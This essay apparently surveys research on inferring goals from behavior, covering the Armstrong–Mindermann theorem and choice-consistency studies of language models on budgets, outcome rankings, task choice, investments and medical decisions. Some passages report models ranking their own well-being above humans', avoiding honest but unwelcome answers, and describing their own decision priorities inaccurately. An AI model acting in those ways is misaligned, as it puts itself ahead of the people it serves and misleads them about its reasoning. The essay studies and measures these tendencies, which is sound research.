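An observer could also learn about people's mistakes from tasks where she already knows the goal. If she pays people to reach a marked square in a maze, she can see how they go wrong, and then look for the same errors when they pursue goals of their own. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because she knows the reward in the paid tasks, which is information that isn't in the policy. A planner that ignores the reward can't explain why people change direction when she moves the marked square, and a planner that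 always does its worst can't explain why they reach it. But she must assume that people make the same kinds of errors in both settings, because behavior can't rule out a planner that is sensible in paid mazes and perverse everywhere else.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) tested whether biases can be learned from behavior, using simulated agents with various biases. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, then used it to infer rewards in new tasks. In another version, with no known rewards, they started the network close to optimal planning and let it adapt. Learning the planner could lead to more accurate reward inference than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. They recommended a compromise between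 learning everything from data and building in what psychologists know about human biases.

The most natural way to find out whether an action was a mistake is to ask the person. If a man says he regrets his unused gym membership, we learn something that we couldn't learn from his attendance record. Formally, though, talking is also behavior, so the theorem applies to it as well. A planner that makes people report the opposite of what they want would fit the same statements. We therefore have to assume that people usually mean what they say about their own goals. That assumption is easier to accept than most theories of human planning, and without it we could hardly learn anything from anyone. But people's answers aren't stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people report about their values, and that people are partly blind to their own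 biases. An observer would still have to decide which of a person's conflicting answers to believe.

Finally, the observer might look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, but he is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, and so are her beliefs about who will win.

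If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it's above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it's below a half. Two programs that do the same thing in this hand can therefore differ inside, and this is evidence that the theorem doesn't cover. (We could also deal her a weak hand against a confident Bob. The first Alice would fold and the second would call.)

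But the code needs interpreting too. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a variable called "chance of winning" may not represent what its name suggests, and brains have no variable names. Even if we read the first program correctly, it also fits an Alice who wants to lose, judges the odds from the cards and then always does the opposite of what would help her lose. To reject that reading, we have to decide when part of a mechanism counts as a goal, and the code doesn't determine the answer.

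## What have choice tests shown about the goals of language models?

Language models are convenient subjects for choice tests because a researcher can ask a fixed copy of a model the same question a thousand times, reword it, and in some cases read off the probability of every possible answer.

### Budgets for GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, the kind of budget problem that economists give people. It had 100 points to divide between two goods, and the prompt listed how many units of each good a point would buy. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets; money now and money in a month; money for itself and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. Each record consisted of 25 problems with random prices, and the researchers collected 100 records for each pair.

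Depending on the goods, between 81 and 95 of the 100 records satisfied GARP. The average CCEI was at least 0.997 for every pair of goods, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for Americans who faced the same problems. The test had plenty of power by the usual measure, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random failed it.

The model's choices became much less consistent when the problem was presented differently. When the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average consistency index fell to between 0.70 and 0.90, even though the budgets were the same. When the model had to pick one of 11 baskets on the budget line, the average was between 0.78 and 0.91. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount.

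The utility functions that Chen and colleagues estimated suggest a possible reason. For all four pairs of goods, the estimates gave the two goods almost equal weight and came close to $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ for quantities $a$ and $b$. A shopper with this utility divides her points in proportion to how much of each good a point buys. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, she spends 75 points on meat and 25 on tomatoes. GPT-3.5 could have followed this rule using only the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods were, and it would have passed GARP every time. The estimates are averages, so they don't prove that it did. But because a simple arithmetic rule also beats random shoppers, beating them is weak evidence of a taste for meat. Chen and colleagues suspect that in unfamiliar formats the model fell back on stock patterns from its training text, such as splitting things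 50-50.

Results differ on whether assigning a model a role changes how consistent its choices are. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made it substantially less likely to satisfy GARP. In an earlier study, Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to decide as a young child, an elderly person or a college graduate, and its consistency barely changed.

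### Rankings of written outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested choices that didn't involve budgets. They had 23 models choose between pairs drawn from about 500 written outcomes, according to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026). The outcomes included a 10% fall in global poverty and the model receiving a kayak. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a utility to each outcome, assuming normally distributed errors. The larger the model, the better a single ranking described its choices, and the rankings held across translation into seven languages and changes in phrasing and labels. In some rankings, models placed their own well-being above that of humans. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

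The good fit is easy to reproduce. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models' choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting. The researchers then tried using the preferred outcomes as incentives for better work, and found no reliable effect. We would wonder about a woman who ranked a kayak first among the prizes and never paddled harder to win one. (A model might, of course, already be doing its best, or might not believe in the prize.)

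Held-back choices are also an easy test, because they involve the same outcomes in the same format. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, changed the outcomes. A model that chooses a cleaner river over a kayak should also choose an even cleaner river over the kayak. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They paired all seven versions with the same 30 other statements and tested each pair 20 times. A model passed a given comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

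| Model | Passes without reasoning | Passes with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was not the most consistent, which counts against the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. Letting a model reason before answering made a bigger difference than size did. The test is strict, since even a dip from 50% to 48% anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. But seven different numbers in random order would be ascending only once in 5,040 tries on average. So these models are far from choosing at random, but their values are also much less tidy than the fitted utilities suggest.

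It is also unclear what the models are ranking. A model that always picked the more pleasant-sounding of two sentences would have perfectly transitive choices, and a fitted utility would predict them well. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and Kleinberg, 2026) gives this worry some support. It studied choices with no right answer, such as what to name a child, and examined 29 aspects of the options, including length, alphabetical order and the mix of vowels. The models had strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of these aspects, but changing how they were asked for a preference could switch an aspect's influence on or off.

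### Noise around one ranking?

Mazeika and colleagues treated the leftover inconsistencies as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption. If every comparison has independent errors from the same distribution, choices must satisfy strong transitivity, the condition that failed for the customers who were offered tea with a free biscuit. In the paper's example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, chose in the Moral Machine dilemmas, and large violations were more frequent than this kind of noise would produce. This is good evidence against one ranking with uniform noise but weaker evidence for several rankings, because strong transitivity also fails when some comparisons are easier than others.

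*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reported a result that looks like the opposite. Each model made choices in 12 sets of moral vignettes. Most of the models' choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, though only GPT-5.2 did well on a stricter version of the test. No model's choices fitted a mixture of rankings in most sets.

The two papers needn't conflict, even though a single ranking is just a mixture with one member, because the lenient test considers only which option wins more than half the time. Suppose a model chooses honesty over loyalty 99% of the time, loyalty over fairness 99% of the time, and honesty over fairness 51% of the time. The winners form a ranking, so the model passes. But no mixture of rankings can produce these numbers, since the first two percentages allow at most 2% of its rankings to put fairness above honesty, and the third requires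 49%. Several rankings may also predict choices better than one and still fail an exact test.

Larger menus would make the exact tests stricter, and they are easy to offer to a language model. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash choose from 8,807 different menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches, more menus than most human shoppers would be willing to complete.

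### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that chooses the kayak never gets a kayak. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, wanted choices with consequences, so they had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They ran three experiments:

- The models chose between a list of items and a list twice as long. Some lists were tedious, such as words to sort alphabetically, and others were creative, such as concepts that needed metaphors.
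- The models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. The researchers based the other 20 on what models had written when told to write anything they liked.
- The models chose which of two professional tasks to start, from a benchmark called GDPval. The researchers stopped them after 300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but the models didn't know this would happen.

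When output length was the same, models chose the shorter list more often if the work was tedious. Questions based on free writing ranked highest for almost every model, often by a wide margin. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. A typical model would choose its highest-ranked type of question over its lowest-ranked type about 97% of the time.

The researchers call the first result tedium aversion, but a goal of avoiding mistakes would also explain it. Unlike the creative tasks, the tedious ones all had checkable answers. A model avoiding mistakes would also choose to sort 40 words instead of 80, but would have no reason to avoid writing extra metaphors.

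Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model's choices among three questions formed a cycle. More capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67 with a standard capability index). They also had stronger preferences, meaning that their fitted choice probabilities were further from 50% (a correlation of 0.51). These findings are related because cycles can become rarer when a model follows its ranking more consistently, even if the ranking itself doesn't change. If a model ranks three questions and follows the ranking 60% of the time on each pair, its choices form a cycle 24% of the time. If it follows the ranking 90% of the time, they form a cycle 9% of the time.

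Some of the cycles also came from the order of the options. If a model always took the first task listed, its choices between tasks would look random, because the researchers randomized the order, and a quarter of all triples would be cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25 across 13 models, which is indistinguishable from zero. They prefer the unfiltered results because a cycle is incoherent whatever caused it. That is reasonable if the concern is that somebody could exploit the model. But the cause matters for inferring which tasks a model prefers, because a model that always takes the first option is following a consistent rule that has nothing to do with the tasks.

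It is also unclear how much the consequences add. Economists pay participants in their experiments because people care about money, so payment gives them a reason to choose carefully. Wang and colleagues say that for a model, the stake is the task itself. But this gives the model a reason to choose carefully only if it cares which task it does, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. More modestly, the design does establish that these dispositions affect what work gets done. This is all Wang and colleagues need, because they define a preference as a stable disposition to choose.

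### Reading the scores directly

A researcher can compute an open-weight model's choice probabilities directly instead of estimating them from repeated answers. The model computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly the softmax model of choice, with the scores as utilities. They showed models pairs of investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They read the scores of seven open models and relied mostly on repeated answers for five proprietary ones.

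The utilities match even an erratic model's choices exactly, so, as with noisy human choices, the test is whether the utilities stay the same from one menu to the next. Buchanan and Foster scored six properties from 0 to 1. All 12 models scored 1 for favoring an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Their scores for transitivity ranged from 0.857 to 1.

The models scored much worse on other tests. When the two investments were identical, a model with no bias would split its probability evenly between the letters and score 1. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1, so they nearly always favored one letter. The researchers also added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two. This shouldn't affect the odds between the original two, but it did in every model. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's score of 0.50 means those odds changed threefold, for example from 50–50 to 75–25. Gemma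 4 had the lowest score, 0.12.

After averaging over both orders to remove the letter bias, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility

$$V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

for an investment with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. A higher $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. It was positive for every model and ranged from 0.003 to 0.011. Consider a safe investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 10% and 25%. The risky one is better if $\beta$ is below about 0.008. So Gemma 4, at 0.004, would usually take the risky investment, and Ministral 3, at 0.011, the safe one. A customer who left the decision to a model would get a different portfolio depending on whose model it was.

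Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity isn't. This is a problem for using choice probabilities to measure how much more a model values one thing than another. Their results cover one-token answers about investments, and a model that reasons first might do better, as GPT-5.4 did in Ajayi and colleagues' test.

### Wrong beliefs or wrong priorities?

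When a model makes a bad medical decision, it may have misjudged the probability of disease or given the wrong weight to the possible errors. Its choices alone can't show which, so Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) also asked for the probability in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They described patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. In one conversation, the model gave the probability $p$ that the patient was ill. In another, it called the patient ill, called the patient healthy or deferred the decision.

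Let $p$ be the probability that the patient is ill, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm, $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness and $c_D$ the cost of deferring. The expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ for calling the patient ill, $p\,c_{FN}$ for calling them healthy and $c_D$ for deferring. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, the model should prefer calling the patient ill to calling them healthy when $p$ is above 20%. The researchers assumed softmax choice and used the stated probabilities to find the cost ratios that best explained each model's decisions. They also asked each model what ratios it used.

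The figures below are the share of decisions that were optimal given a set of costs and the relevant probability:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs refitted after the prompt included its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

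The models described their own priorities poorly. The fitted costs had an unfair advantage, since they were estimated from the same decisions they were then used to explain, but this seems unlikely to account for a gap of 58 points. Some of the consistency reveals little about how the models weigh the two kinds of error, though, because in some settings they almost always deferred, and a cost of deferring close to zero is enough to explain that.

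In the last column, models deferred less when the prompt repeated the probability they had stated, as if their implied cost of deferring had risen. Repeating the number should have changed nothing if they were already acting on it. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probability would improve decisions. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvements when they assumed that only the models' beliefs changed, and 0.75 when they allowed the implied costs to change as well.

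The researchers conclude that giving a model better information also changes its effective preferences. Alternatively, the model's unprompted decisions may never have used the stated probability, in which case the original cost estimates were wrong. The researchers found that adding random noise to the stated probabilities hardly affected the estimates, but this doesn't rule out that the model states one probability and acts on another.

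Their method worked better for changing priorities. When the prompt specified which costs a model should use, the model's implied costs usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far, and they sometimes moved the wrong way. The shift in implied costs predicted the improvement in decisions, with a correlation of 0.91. So separating beliefs from costs is useful for describing some interventions but misleading for others.

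### Training a model to pass

Andrews proposes using violations of the axioms as a score for AI systems, or as a penalty during training. Besides the tests for budgets and bets, he includes one for probabilities. Suppose a model gives rain a 60% chance and dry weather a 50% chance. Someone could sell it two bets, one paying \$1 if it rains and one paying \$1 if it stays dry, for \$1.10 in total, and pay out only \$1 whatever the weather. The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked, here five cents (ten cents on two \$1 bets). By a theorem of de Finetti, the penalty is zero exactly when some consistent set of probabilities fits all the probabilities the model gave.

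None of these penalties requires a human to label the right answer. A developer can generate unlimited problems, reword them, and count a violation whenever the model answers two versions of the same problem inconsistently. A second model could search for problems on which the first commits violations.

Andrews points out that a model with no coherence violations could have any objective. For example, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have chosen levels of risk aversion, with extra penalties for favoring a letter, forming cycles or reacting to an irrelevant third option. One copy had a target $\beta$ of 0.0001 and the other 0.0045. On investments they hadn't seen in training, the estimates were 0.00009 and 0.0046. Given a choice between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 10% with a standard deviation of 40%, the first copy should favor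 the risky investment and the second the safe one. Their consistency scores don't reveal this difference, since both copies scored at least 0.98 for treating identical investments alike and at least 0.95 for transitivity.

Training can also make a pass weaker evidence of a stable goal. Suppose that 90% of systems with a stable goal would pass some test, and only 1% of systems without one. A pass then multiplies the odds of a stable goal by 90. If developers train every system on such tests until 85% of those without a stable goal also pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. The test is still a fair measure of the behavior it covers. If a customer wants an agent that nobody can trick into a losing series of trades, a pass on fresh problems is still good news, however the agent learned to pass.

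A penalty on GARP violations can even reward a model for following a rule that ignores what the goods are. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods satisfies GARP at any prices, and so does one that applies the square-root rule that fits GPT-3.5. Training could produce a rule like that, and the model would then satisfy GARP in every purchasing task without providing evidence of how it would act in other tasks. It would be more informative to test choices that the training didn't cover, such as whether a model trained on investments shows the same caution when it decides whether to delete a file.

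### How many agents?

A consistency test has to compare choices by the same agent. This is easy with the woman in the café, but one set of model weights can produce answers as an economist, a child or a nameless assistant. Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within the batch, since it isn't clear that different roles should agree. This is sensible, but if we go further and count every prompt as a separate agent, no two choices can ever conflict, just as no choices conflict if we describe each drink together with its menu. Testing only within batches also doesn't show whether an agent's old choices are any guide to its choices on a new assignment, which is what a user giving it one wants to know.

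Trhlik and colleagues measured how much the writing task affects models' choices when the models aren't given a persona. Five models made choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has better vibes or a longer life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, and 37% of these comparisons showed a significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, was the least. Relative to its own average across contexts, each model ranked richer countries higher when there was no context and poorer countries higher in video scripts. Asking with no context, the usual method, therefore doesn't give the average of a model's choices in the other contexts.

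They also repeated the utility experiment with 50 outcomes. The broad order across categories stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47 between kinds of document. For example, a model that treated one life in one region as worth two in another might treat it as worth five in a different kind of document. Paraphrasing the question, the kind of check earlier studies had relied on, had a far smaller effect.

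Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found more stability. They had nine open-weight models generate preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. Each model's most likely answers settled quickly under repeated sampling, and the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. The two findings are compatible, since rewording a question about restaurants doesn't change what the answer is for. But the models disagreed even about the most likely answers, so a preference measured in one model is weak evidence about another's. The same caution applies to settings, since GPT-5.4 behaved quite differently with reasoning switched on than with it off.

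These results are compatible with stable preferences, because context may change what a good answer is while the model's underlying values stay the same. People also write differently for a newspaper and for Reddit, and a guest who leaves the last apple at dinner may take it at home. Different models also often have similar preferences, which gives some support to the view that those preferences are stable. In Wang and colleagues' study, the median rank correlation between two models' preferences over types of question was about 0.79. Chance would not produce that correlation, but similar training could, even if it gave the models nothing we would call a goal.

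A skeptic will reply that a forced choice produces an answer even when the model has no preference. When a model has to say "A" or "B" about two identical investments, it picks one only because the format requires an answer. The same may be true of two unrelated outcomes that no one had ever asked it to compare. On this view, the fitted utility describes the model and the questionnaire together, so attributing it to the model alone would be a mistake.

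The evidence favors the defender when one option is clearly better. It favors the skeptic when the options are close, and also on strengths of preference and exchange rates, which vary with the question format even when the ranking of the options doesn't. More data from the same questionnaire won't settle the cases in between. A better test is to estimate a model's preferences in one setting and use them to predict its behavior in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) sets up this kind of comparison by estimating a utility function once from ten standard choice tasks and again from how the model plays strategic games. If the two estimates disagreed, the utility function from the choice tasks would be a poor basis for predicting how the model treats an opponent.
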